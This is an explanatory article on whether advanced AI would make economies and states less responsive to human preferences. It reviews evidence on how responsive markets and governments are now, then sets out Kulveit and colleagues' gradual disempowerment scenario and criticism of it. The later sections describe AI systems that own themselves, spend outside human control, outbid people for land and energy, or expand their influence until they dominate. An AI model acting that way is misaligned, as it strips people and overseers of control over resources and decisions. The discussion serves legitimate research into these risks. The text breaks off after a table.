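# Whether advanced AI would make economies less responsive to human preferences than markets and states are now

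## What it means for an economy to respond to human preferences

The responsiveness of an economy or a government is how much its actions would change if people's preferences changed. Factories that build more bicycles when more people want them are responsive, and so is a government that ends a war when voters turn against it. Economists have mostly studied the first kind of responsiveness, which they call consumer sovereignty, and political scientists the second, which they call representation. Work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) considers both together. People influence firms and governments partly because both need their labour, and AI systems that could do the same work might weaken that influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out the best-known version of this worry, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the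 state step by step, without any AI seizing power. How serious the worry is depends in part on how closely markets and states already follow people's preferences, which they do unevenly.

### Responding and matching

An economy responds to human preferences to the extent that its output would change to match if people wanted something else and everything else stayed the same. Suppose a town eats 1,000 white loaves a day and its bakers bake 1,000. The match is weak evidence that the bakers respond to the town, since they might own ovens that can bake nothing else. If half the town came to prefer rye, fully responsive bakers would switch to 500 rye loaves and weakly responsive ones would manage 100. Bakers who would still bake only white loaves are unresponsive, even if the town is content with white bread now.

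Political scientists have separate words for the two things. Matsusaka (2025) distinguishes congruence, the closeness of a legislator's actions to what constituents would like, from responsiveness, which researchers estimate as a correlation between the two. In its simplest form the relation is

G = a + bW

where W is the amount of some policy that people want, G is the amount they get, and b is how far G moves when W rises by one. Take three districts that want to spend 10, 20 and 30 million on roads. If they get 20, 30 and 40 million, b is 1 and the government is fully responsive, yet every district gets 10 million more than it wants. If all three get 20 million, b is 0. The middle district then has exactly the roads it wants, from a government that would take no notice if it changed its mind.

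A correlation between what people want and what they get also doesn't show that their preferences caused the outcome. Voters and politicians may both be reacting to the same event, or politicians may have persuaded voters to want what the politicians already planned to do. Similarly, if firms use advertising to fit people's wants to their products, the two will match closely, so a close match is weak evidence that firms are responding to consumers.

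### Welfare and fairness

Welfare is how well people's lives go, which does not always match how much influence they have. A small child may be warm, well fed and loved while having almost no say in where the family lives. Tobacco firms can respond faithfully to smokers' demand and still leave the smokers worse off. Economists usually trace the term "consumer sovereignty" to a 1936 book by William Harold Hutt, and Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, points out that Hutt gave consumers' welfare only passing attention. Hutt focused on why consumers should have so much power over production, and his main answer was that it promotes political and social stability.

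A slave with an indulgent master is a harder case than the child. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes the Roman view that a slave lacked freedom however much latitude the master gave. The slave's wishes may well change what happens on any given day, so the master is responsive by the simple counterfactual test, but only as long as the master's goodwill lasts. People who can withhold money, votes or labour have more durable influence, and it makes sense to ask of any responsive system what would happen if those in charge stopped caring. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the problem for whole populations. Humans could stay numerous and prosperous, and keep their formal authority, while losing any real influence over where civilization goes. The paper counts this loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain that influence.

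An economy can be responsive without being fair, because it can respond strongly to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. Markets weigh preferences by purchasing power, the share of total spending that a person or group can direct. In *Human Action*, the economist Ludwig von Mises compared the market to an election in which "no vote is cast in vain". He noted that publishers print lyric poetry for the few as well as detective stories for the many, whereas votes for the losing side in a political election do not directly influence policy. He conceded that the rich have more votes in the market, but argued that consumers had given them those votes by buying from those who served them well. This defence is weaker for inherited or seized fortunes, and the weights remain unequal even if it justifies them.

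Elections give each voter an equal say. In *Polyarchy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1971) described a key characteristic of democracy as the government's continuing responsiveness to the preferences of its citizens, "considered as political equals". But as Posner and Weyl (2015) explain in *Voting Squared*, equal votes give no extra weight to people with more at stake, so a majority that cares a little can override a minority that cares a great deal. Spending does reflect how much people care, but it also reflects how much money they have, so a rich person with a mild liking for horse racing can outbid a poor person who badly needs a clinic.

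Sometimes no single option is what the majority wants. Ingham (2013) describes a war that a country can escalate, end or continue at its present level. Suppose a third of the citizens rank the options, from best to worst, as continue, escalate, end; another third rank them escalate, end, continue; and the rest rank them end, continue, escalate. Two thirds then prefer continuing to escalating, two thirds prefer escalating to ending, and two thirds prefer ending to continuing. Whatever the government does, a large majority would prefer one of the other options. The government can still respond to some of its citizens, but an observer who calls it responsive has to specify which citizens it responds to.

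### Explicit and implicit channels

People's preferences reach firms and governments through several channels. The explicit ones are actions people take to get what they want: buying or refusing to buy, voting, striking, and pressing for regulation. When shoppers switch brands, revenue moves from one to the other, and if enough of them switch, production follows. Voters can remove a government. Strikers stop an employer's output until it offers better terms.

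Regulation matters most where there are externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and so are missing from its price. The price of steel covers ore, fuel and wages, but usually not the harm that smoke from the mill does to people living downwind. Those people may never buy steel, so they can't put pressure on the mill by refusing to buy it. Their wish for cleaner air affects the mill only if a court, a tax or a rule makes the smoke costly to the mill's owners, or if the neighbours can pay the owners to stop polluting.

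The implicit channel works even when nobody is voting or complaining. Firms and states depend on people's work, taxes and consent, which gives them a reason to attend to what people want. An employer short of staff has to offer wages and conditions that people will accept. A government funded by taxes on its people's earnings gains when they are healthy, educated and free to do productive work. Soldiers and officials can stall or refuse orders, which limits what a ruler can use them for. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both kinds of channel.

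People's ability to influence an economy through deliberate acts such as spending, striking and voting depends partly on the economy's need for their work. Wages supply most of the money that households spend. A strike works only because the employer needs the strikers, so a right to strike would achieve very little at a factory that runs without workers. Voting depends less directly on people being useful, though a government still has to count the votes honestly and obey the result.

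A central authority could also learn what people want without markets. The encyclopedia article *Consumer Sovereignty* separates the principle that production should serve consumers' preferences from the freedom to trade, and notes that the authority could find out those preferences through questionnaires or votes. In principle, then, an economy with no shops could be highly responsive, but it would need a way to find out what people want and something that obliged the authority to act on the answers.

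### Output, income and automation

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. "Final" means that a loaf of bread counts at its selling price and the flour in it does not count again. GDP does not depend on whose preferences the goods satisfy, so a yacht adds as much as hospital equipment of the same price. An economy can therefore grow very fast while fewer and fewer people's preferences direct what it produces.

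The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of productive assets such as machines, buildings and software. Most households live mainly on what they earn from work, so a falling labour share tends to reduce their purchasing power relative to that of people who own a lot of capital, unless these households come to own more capital themselves or the state transfers income to them.

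Full automation is a state in which machines can do all economically valuable work, so human labour no longer limits output and firms can expand by adding machines alone. People might still work, for pleasure or because some customers like human service. This definition does not specify who owns the machines.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying or allocating resources, on behalf of a person or firm. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, does what the people it serves want. Alignment therefore depends on whom the system serves. An agent that cuts its owner's costs by sending waste downstream may be perfectly aligned with its owner but not with the people who drink the water.

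People can hand work to an AI agent without losing influence. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects to measures that treat all use of AI alike, and points out that people who have AI write all their code are not necessarily disempowered. Such a programmer may have as much control over the finished program as before, or more. As with the bakers, the counterfactual test is whether the program would do something different if the programmer wanted it to.

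### Losing a share and losing a living

Suppose an economy has ten people. Nine of them spend 5 units each and the tenth spends 55, so total spending is 100. If the nine all change their tastes, say from meat to vegetables, they move 45% of demand. If total spending then rises to 1,000 while the nine still spend 5 units each and prices stay the same, the nine are no poorer, but the same change of taste moves only 4.5% of demand.

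| | Before growth | After growth |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 100 | 1,000 |
| Spending by each of the nine | 5 | 5 |
| Spending by the tenth person | 55 | 955 |
| Share of demand the nine can move | 45% | 4.5% |

The nine can still get their vegetables, because their 45 units are worth as much to a grocer as they were before. Mises's point about lyric poetry holds for them too. But they now have less influence over whatever the ten share or compete for, such as which inventions attract investment, what happens to a piece of land, and which political campaigns get funded.

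Some decisions cannot be split up the way grocery orders can, and in those decisions people who hold a minority of the money may have no influence, even before any growth. *Influence in Weighted Committees* measures a member's influence as the probability that a random change in that member's preferences changes the group's choice. If the ten people decided by majority of units, as shareholders do by majority of shares, the tenth person's 55 units would always win and each of the other nine would have zero influence. With one vote each, any six of the nine could decide the outcome in either the small economy or the large one, provided that the tenth could not buy the result.

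The fall from 45% to 4.5% is an example of relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks while they stay as well off as before or even become richer. Absolute disempowerment is the loss of the means to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment through prices. Suppose each of the nine needs food that costs 4 units, and the tenth person starts bidding for farmland to use for other things. If the price of food rises to 8 units, the nine can no longer afford it, even though their incomes haven't fallen and the economy has grown tenfold. But growth could just as well make food cheaper, and the tenth person may have no use for the land.

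Redistribution can prevent the absolute loss and still leave a relative one. A 10% tax on the tenth person's 955 units, divided equally among the other nine, would give each of them about 10.6 more units. At the old prices, they would be three times as rich as they were at the start, but their share of spending would be about 14%, less than a third of what it had been.

One group's loss of relative influence can benefit most other people, as it did when industry grew and the European aristocracy lost much of its share. So the first question about AI is whose preferences would count for less and whose for more. Influence might pass to a few owners of capital, to a wider public, or to AI systems whose spending followed no person's wishes. How people lose influence also matters, because those who lost bargaining power at work might keep their vote, though it might not make up for the loss.

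In a 2026 exchange on policy responsiveness in the *Journal of Public Policy*, Scudder and Grillos recommend judging present democracies by comparing real cases across countries, periods, issues and social groups, rather than against zero or perfect responsiveness. They note that a government may match its citizens' wishes to some degree merely because politicians and citizens happen to agree, and that perfect obedience to a majority could mean tyranny over everyone else. For an economy run largely by AI, the matching comparison is with the markets and governments that people have now, including the weight these give to wealth and the harms they leave out of prices.

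## How far governments and markets follow people's preferences today

Most of what political scientists know about whom governments respond to comes from the United States. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what Americans at different incomes wanted with what the federal government later did. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy. Several news outlets reported that the findings showed the country to be an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page did not conclude this. Other researchers have since reanalysed the same data and reached much milder conclusions.

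### Average citizens, the affluent and interest groups

Gilens had gathered national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular policy change, such as giving the president a line-item veto or cutting Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. The 2014 article uses 1,779 of these questions. For each one, the researchers checked whether the change happened within four years of the survey. About a third of the changes did.

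Few surveys include enough people at any one income to measure that group's support reliably, so Gilens used the whole sample to fit a curve relating support to respondents' income percentile. He took the predicted support at the 50th percentile to represent average citizens and at the 90th to represent the economic elite. He also recorded the positions of 43 organised interests, including the Chamber of Commerce, the United Auto Workers and the National Rifle Association. An index of these positions rises with the number of groups in favour of a change and falls with the number against it.

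The main analysis is a regression of the form

P = a + b₁M + b₂R + b₃G

where P is 1 if the policy changed and 0 if it did not, M is support among average citizens, R is support among the affluent, and G is the interest-group index. M and R are in log-odds: if a proportion p favours a change, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% support becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 1.4. Each coefficient estimates how far the outcome moves with one group's support when the other two stay fixed. Gilens and Page based their claim about independent influence on these coefficients.

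| | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with the other two held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that average citizens' support for a policy change predicts its adoption quite well on its own, but predicts almost nothing once the model includes the preferences of the affluent. They estimated that a change had about an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people favoured it, and about a 45% chance if four in five did. In the same model, the chance of adoption barely changed with the support of average citizens.

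The estimates depend on a correction for survey error. Support among the two income groups is so highly correlated (0.94) that an ordinary regression gave implausible results. Gilens and Page attributed part of this correlation to errors that affect both groups at once, as when a question's wording pushes everyone towards yes. They compared 116 sets of near-identical questions and attributed 17% of the shared variation to such errors. Removing it lowered the correlation to 0.78.

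Bashir (2015) points out in *Testing Inferences about American politics* that the three groups in this model together account for only about 7% of the variation in American policy outcomes. If the coefficients for average citizens and the affluent are swapped, the model still predicts nearly the same number of policy changes. Even when at least 80% of affluent people favoured a change, it passed only 52% of the time, compared with 47% for changes with the same level of support among middle-income people.

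### When the rich and the middle disagree

The rich and the middle class seldom want opposite policies. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed Gilens's data and found that majorities of the two groups took the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies (89.6%) and disagreed on the other 185.

| | Policies | Adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle in favour, rich opposed | 78 | 20 | 26% |
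| Rich in favour, middle opposed | 107 | 40 | 37% |

A group wins when a change it wants passes or a change it opposes fails. By that measure, the rich won 98 times and the middle class 87, a split of 53% to 47% that could easily be due to chance. Branham and colleagues estimate the advantage of the rich at about one extra bill every other year.

But a group that opposes a change can get its way without having any influence, because most proposed changes fail regardless of who supports them. If Congress had picked the 60 policies it passed at random from the 185, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87, because the middle more often preferred to leave things as they were. In fact, the rich won about 98 times and the middle about 87, so the near-even split reflects a modest tilt towards the rich. The adoption rates in the table also suggest this tilt, with borderline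 statistical significance.

People at the 10th income percentile did worse. Changes that only the poor favoured passed 19% of the time, no more often than changes that none of the three income groups wanted. Changes favoured by the middle and the poor but not the rich passed 20% of the time, while changes that only the rich favoured passed 38% of the time. These rates are based on few policies (54 in one case, 91 in the other), and all three groups agreed on about 80% of policies.

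When the rich won, policy sometimes moved to the left. Of the changes that passed over the middle's objections, Branham and colleagues classed 15 as conservative and 8 as liberal, including wider access to the abortion pill RU-486. Over the 22 years, the middle never won a conservative change that the rich opposed.

### Influence and coincidence

Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argues that the American middle class could be getting policies it likes without having any influence, because the rich want the same things. He argues that this would explain why the middle class doesn't revolt. The two groups can share priorities even when they differ in how much they support a policy. In one of his examples, 72% of the middle and 60% of the rich want more money for schools, while 52% of the middle and 40% of the rich want a higher minimum wage. The groups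 are 12 points apart on both questions, but a politician who followed either group's priorities would fund schools first. Among the policies in Gilens's data on which the two groups' support differs by more than 10 points, the correlation between their levels of support is still 0.68.

*The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens's reply to Enns, is right by the counterfactual test of whether policy would change if people's preferences did. If policy follows the rich and middle-income people merely agree with them, middle-income people get the policies they want only as long as that agreement lasts.

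It is harder to establish whether middle-income and poor people have influence of their own. In an earlier book, *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens tried to isolate that influence by keeping only the policies on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this step can make a government appear to ignore the poor. As an invented example, suppose that policies the rich like more than the poor do are generally easier to pass than policies the poor like more, and that equal numbers of each type have 50% support among the poor.

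| Support among the poor | Adoption rate, policies the rich like more | Adoption rate, policies the poor like more | Adoption rate, both types together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | (none) | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 70% | (none) | 35% | 35% |

Within each type, policies pass more often when more of the poor support them. This relation disappears when the types are combined, an example of Simpson's paradox, because the policies with the most support among the poor are mostly of the type that is hard to pass. When Enns corrected for this in the real data, the coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33 and the coefficient for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. The uncorrected method would also imply that women's preferences had no effect on American policy, even though women are more than half the population.

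These corrected figures are not evidence of equal influence either. When Enns simulated a government that responded only to the rich, the poor still appeared to have as much influence under his corrected method, because the two groups' opinions are so alike. The correction also sets aside the higher pass rate, at any given level of support, of policies that are more popular with the rich than with the poor, which could be a result of the rich's influence. Enns leaves that possibility open, but notes that most of the rich opposed some of these policies, such as a 1986 cut to Medicare that 17% of the rich and 6% of the poor favoured.

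The original regression also has problems. According to Enns, its results depend on the size of the correction for shared survey error, and Gilens and Page probably made that correction too large. Bashir ran simulations in which average citizens had real influence, with a true coefficient of about 0.4, and the method estimated virtually no influence in more than a fifth of them. This is weaker evidence against the regression than it looks, because he had discarded about 95% of his simulated datasets for not resembling the real one closely enough. Without that filter, and without converting the outcome to a yes or no, the near-zero result appears less than 1% of the time.

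Because the income groups' preferences are too similar to separate, Enns compares the public as a whole with interest groups, whose positions are quite different. Policy follows the public (a coefficient of 3.11) at least as closely as it follows business groups (2.37), and it follows both more closely than mass-membership groups such as unions (1.11). The difference between the public and business groups is not statistically significant.

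None of these figures covers the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn between them. Gilens and Page suspected that multimillionaires and billionaires held much of the influence they had detected, but they couldn't test this with their data. *Concentration of Campaign Contributions and the Impact of Wealth* gives some indirect evidence. The share of American political donations that comes from wealthy individuals has grown nearly fivefold, and politicians who receive more of this money are more likely to vote in line with wealthy people's interests. The paper argues that the money causes the votes, although donors also have good reason to give to politicians who already agree with them.

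Better evidence of influence comes from cases in which some people's votes begin to count for reasons unrelated to what they want, as happened in Brazil in the 1990s. Paper ballots there required voters to write down a candidate's name or number, and officials threw out the votes of many people with little schooling because they had filled in their ballots wrongly. Electronic voting machines, which displayed candidates' photographs, prevented about a tenth of all votes from being thrown out. Thomas Fujiwara's *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015) compares states that the machines reached at different times. Where the machines arrived, state governments moved spending towards health care, and less educated mothers had more prenatal visits and fewer underweight babies. Better educated mothers, whose votes had already been counted under the old system, saw no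 such change.

### Other democracies

Policy tilts towards the rich in Europe as well as in the United States. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Persson and Sundell (2023) matched surveys on about 3,000 policy proposals, covering 30 European countries and nearly forty years, with records of whether governments carried the proposals out. Governments carried out proposals that the top fifth of earners supported slightly more often than those that the bottom fifth supported, and middle earners fell in between. Persson and Sundell measured how well policy matched opinion, and they say that their data can show correlations but not causes.

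They also tested whether high economic inequality, loose campaign finance rules, weak unions or low turnout explained the gap, and found no systematic evidence for any of these popular explanations. The union result matters here because unions are one way workers can turn their usefulness to employers into political influence. One would expect the poor to do relatively better where unions are strong. They did not in these data, although a comparison of national averages could easily miss such an effect.

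*Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe (2023)*, a chapter that pools data from Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, reports a wider gap. It applies Gilens's methods and finds that in all four countries, which have strong welfare states, policy corresponds much better to the preferences of affluent citizens than to those of low- and middle-income citizens. Enns's criticism of those methods may apply here too, so the gap could be smaller than it appears.

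Some of the inequality is present before anyone takes office. *The party road to representation* (Schakel and Burgoon, 2021) compared public opinion with party platforms in 39 democracies between 1985 and 2017, weighting each party by its seats in parliament. The platforms matched the preferences of richer people more closely than those of poorer people, so a parliament would still favour the better off even if its parties kept every promise. Left-wing parties had the same bias, but it was weaker, and they reflected the preferences of the poor better than right-wing parties did.

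People's influence on policy may differ more by party than by income. In the 2015 article, Enns found that strong Democrats and strong Republicans disagree about policy far more than the rich and the middle do, so one side can lose out by much more. In *The Party or the Purse?* (2019), Lax, Phillips and Zelizer considered income and party together across 49 US Senate votes and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent.

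### What prices do well

Firms can use prices to find out what people will buy, without surveying them. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek imagined that a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or that a source of tin runs out. In either case the price rises, and people everywhere use less tin and look for substitutes, although hardly any of them know why. Prices thus combine facts about wants and costs that no single person knows, and give buyers and sellers a reason to act on them.

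The effect is easiest to see where prices start to work better. Fishermen in Kerala, in southern India, used to land their catch at their home beach almost every day. Some beaches ran out of fish while others nearby had so much that sellers threw it away. In *The Digital Provide* (2007), Robert Jensen studied what happened as mobile phone coverage spread along the coast from 1997. Fishermen called ahead and sailed to wherever buyers were paying most. Waste, which had been 5–8% of the catch, nearly disappeared. Consumers paid about 4% less for fish, and fishermen's profits rose by about 8%.

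Markets respond to people's wishes about goods such as sardines faster than any parliament does. They also cater for several tastes at once, which Mises saw as the advantage of spending over voting. That advantage shrinks where a product is expensive to create, because a firm then needs enough customers to cover the cost. Joel Waldfogel's *Preference Externalities* (2003) examines American radio, where black and white listeners tended to prefer different stations. Black listeners had more to listen to in cities where more black people lived, but a larger white population brought them no such benefit. Markets, too, can therefore fail to serve a small group with unusual tastes, even if its members are as rich as everyone else.

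### Who does the spending

Money is very unevenly distributed, and so is people's influence on markets. Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm, estimated that the top tenth of American earners accounted for 49.2% of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 36% three decades earlier and the highest share in records going back to 1989. If the estimate is right, an average household in the top tenth spends nearly nine times as much as an average household in the other nine tenths.

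The Moody's estimate, which is inferred from data on income and saving, may be too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which asks households directly what they buy, found that the entire top fifth of households accounted for only about 39% of spending in 2023. Such surveys tend to miss some of what rich people spend, so the truth probably lies between the two estimates. Even by the lower estimate, the average household in the top fifth spends about two and a half times as much as the average household in the other four fifths.

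The consequences are most serious for goods that take years of investment. Belen Pedrique and colleagues, in *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases* (2013), counted the new medicines that regulators approved between 2000 and 2011. Only four of the 336 wholly new drugs were for diseases such as malaria, tuberculosis and sleeping sickness, which together made up about a tenth of the world's burden of illness. The people who needed such drugs badly wanted them but had little money to pay for them. Charities and governments have since funded more of this research, adding purchasing power that the patients lack.

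### Other ways in which markets fall short

A seller with few competitors may set a price that excludes buyers who would pay more than the product costs to make. If a medicine costs $5 to make and its only maker earns most by charging $50, a patient who would pay at most $30 goes without. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, 2020) estimated that in 1980 the average American firm charged 21% more than the cost of making one more unit, and that by 2016 it charged 61% more. Other economists find much smaller increases, depending on which expenses they count as part of that cost.

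Externalities, the effects a business has on outsiders, can do more harm than the value the business adds to the economy. In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (2011), Nicholas Muller, Robert Mendelsohn and William Nordhaus put a money value on the illness, early deaths and other harm caused by each industry's air pollution. The damage from coal-fired power stations exceeded the value they added. People downwind had more success in reducing pollution as voters than as customers. In 1990 Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit, and by 2020 total American emissions of the gas had fallen by more than 90%, partly because natural gas was cheap.

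Some products sell because people misjudge themselves. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), found that members on a monthly contract went so rarely that they paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. The gyms responded accurately to what people chose, but those choices reflected how often members hoped to exercise.

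Social media can trap even people who judge their own interests well. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. The average answer was $59 if everyone else stayed. If their fellow students left too, users would have paid $28 on average to make that happen. Many of them would rather live in a world without the app, but no student can buy that alone, so the market conveys their individual demand for TikTok to the company without conveying their shared wish to be rid of it.

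### What GDP leaves out, and whether governments chase it

Because GDP values most goods at their market prices, it gives people's preferences the same weight that markets do and omits most of what markets omit. It does include public services, mostly valued at what they cost to provide, and an estimate of the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes. It excludes unpaid care and housework, leisure, and most damage to health and nature. Simon Kuznets, who built the first official American income accounts, warned Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income".

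American GDP rose every year from 2014 to 2017, while life expectancy fell from 78.9 to 78.6 years and annual deaths from drug overdoses rose from about 47,000 to about 70,000. Sales of prescription opioids, which had helped start the epidemic, counted towards GDP, as did the emergency care and addiction treatment that followed. The deaths reduced GDP only through lost work and spending.

GDP growth also gives more weight to the rich. If one person in an economy earns 90 units and another earns 10, a 10% rise in the first person's income adds 9 units, and doubling the second person's income adds 10. A government that cared only about growth would value these almost equally.

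Few governments care only about growth. In 2020 most governments closed shops, schools and offices to slow the spread of COVID-19, and British output fell by about a tenth. US law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, and many other central banks aim mainly to control inflation. Voters in rich countries often block new housing and limit immigration, even when economists tell them that more of both would raise output.

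GDP still strongly influences governments. Growth brings in tax revenue and jobs, and voters tend to punish governments for recessions. European Union rules limit deficits to 3% of GDP and debt to 60%, so a country may borrow more as its GDP grows. China's government announces a growth target in most years. *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou, 2005) found that Chinese provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted when their provinces grew fast, although later researchers have disputed how much growth mattered. Some rulers care enough about the figure to falsify it. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Luis Martínez, 2022) compared official statistics with satellite measurements of light at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%.

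Several international bodies are trying to make governments rely less on GDP. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, has published regular comparisons of health, housing, social ties and life satisfaction since 2011. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted new rules for national accounts that treat natural resource depletion as a cost of production and give more prominence to net domestic product, which subtracts such costs. Two months later the UN secretary-general appointed an expert group led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig to recommend measures for countries to use alongside GDP. Better statistics would let voters see more of what happens to them. But no government loses money or office merely because an indicator of loneliness gets worse, whereas it may lose either when output falls.

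### How responsive, and to whom

Democratic governments respond to the public as a whole, but slowly and incompletely. A change that four in five Americans want has about an even chance of becoming law within four years. Governments probably respond somewhat more to people with comfortable incomes than to the poor, but the size of that gap is uncertain because the two groups mostly want the same things. No one knows how much more they respond to billionaires. For ordinary goods, markets respond faster and in much finer detail than governments, but they give a rich household several times the weight of a typical one. Markets respond badly to wishes that people can satisfy only by acting together, and hardly at all to harm to people who are not customers, until a government steps in.

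Some groups have little influence over either markets or governments. A villager with sleeping sickness has little to spend and no vote in the countries where drug companies do their research. Farm animals and people not yet born have no money or votes.

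## The argument that people lose influence once their work is not needed

Almost everyone has some influence in today's markets and elections, however unequal, and almost everyone can do work that someone will pay for. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this influence depends partly on people's work being needed. In their scenario of gradual disempowerment, published in January 2025, people eventually lose their influence and cannot regain it.

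### The six claims

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence these systems both through deliberate acts and because the systems need their labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people have.
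5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues grant that present systems do not fully satisfy people's preferences. For their scenario, they assume only that people have some influence to lose.

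The claim about work is harder to check because no modern economy has run without its people's labour. The closest real cases are states that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as examples of governments that can take less notice of their citizens.

The claim about bad incentives starts from failures that already happen, such as a factory saving money by dumping waste. The factory needs managers to plan the dumping and drivers to do it, and any of them might refuse, resign or tell a reporter. In the scenario, harmful industries can easily find competent AI workers. If those workers simply did as the owners asked, the factory would face fewer obstacles to polluting than it does now.

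### How wages, spending and decisions slip away

In the US economy at the start of the scenario, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and the labour share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century. People therefore do most of the producing and buying, and most of them earn what they spend by working. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, a customer can count on finding a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and can afford it by working for pay too.

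Four pressures push firms to replace people. The most obvious is competition. Once AI systems choose suppliers and investments faster and better than managers do, a firm that insists on human approval loses business to firms that don't. AI labour is also easier to expand. A hospital that wants another radiologist may have to wait years for someone to train, whereas another copy of an AI system needs only the computing power to run it. By law, employers also owe human workers minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions, but they owe AI systems almost nothing comparable. Finally, people adjust before the change arrives. A student who expects software to do most translation in ten years has little reason to train as a translator, so customers may turn to software sooner because translators are scarce.

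In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. As long as some tasks still need people, cheap machine work can make those tasks more valuable, much as cheap flour helps bakers. When only a few such tasks remain, the whole workforce competes for them and pay falls. If the model is right, good wages in the early years of automation would be weak evidence against the scenario.

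When wages collapse, households without other income lose purchasing power, so firms have less reason to make what those households want. Workers also lose the influence they had through strikes.

People also stop making many of the decisions. Firms let AI systems handle hiring, investment and purchasing, and households let them choose products. People could in principle check this work, but it may be too fast, extensive and complicated for them to check much of it. Some AI systems might in effect own themselves, and so spend money that no person controls.

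In the milder version of the outcome, relative disempowerment, GDP might rise every year while a growing share of the economy went into building computers to run calculations that no person wanted or understood. In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might stay cheap even if people could no longer afford housing.

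Earlier writers described parts of this scenario. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes an economy that drifts from human control until it has no relation to people. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) warns of a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes society better at getting whatever it can measure, and of a sudden one in which AI systems that try to expand their influence come to dominate. Andrew Critch's "production web" (2021) is a group of automated companies that prefer to trade with one another because doing so is faster. Eventually they no longer need people as workers or customers, and have no commercial reason to protect them. Kulveit and colleagues extended these mainly economic stories to culture and the state.

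### How economy, culture and state reinforce one another

Culture here includes beliefs, customs and values as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. That limit would disappear if AI systems could write, spread and read cultural material themselves. An ideology hostile to people could then survive without human followers.

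Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to reduce governments' need for people as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and judges. Elections might continue, but a government that drew its revenue from AI firms and could stop protests before they grew would lose little by ignoring voters.

Voters may not be able to make the state rein in the economy, because businesses can use money to change laws and opinions for the worse, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, nobody need go hungry, but people then depend for their living on a state that needs very little from them. Firms, governments and individuals all have their own reasons to adopt AI, so none of them can be relied on to restrain the others.

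These links could also work in people's favour. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed published criticism of the scenario's economics, starts from roughly this point. If the economy, culture and the state all serve people fairly well at first, they might help keep one another that way, because people with money can pay for the culture they like and support politicians who protect their interests. A feedback loop strengthens whichever change comes first, so the argument depends heavily on whether people would lose their economic power.

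### Whether the income would still go to people

Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages. But the income from production has to go to someone. If AI systems earn no wages, all of it goes to the owners of capital, who are people, so humanity's share of spending would stay at 100%.

How income is divided among people is a separate question. In a hypothetical population of ten, total income is 100 units, 60 from wages and 40 from capital. Each person earns 6 in wages. One of them owns 70% of the capital, and the other nine share the rest equally. Automation then turns all income into capital income. Total income would probably grow too, but keeping it at 100 makes the shares easier to compare.

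| | Large owner | Other nine | Ends that no person chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 34 | 66 | 0 |
| After automation | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| After, with half of all income taxed and shared equally | 40 | 60 | 0 |
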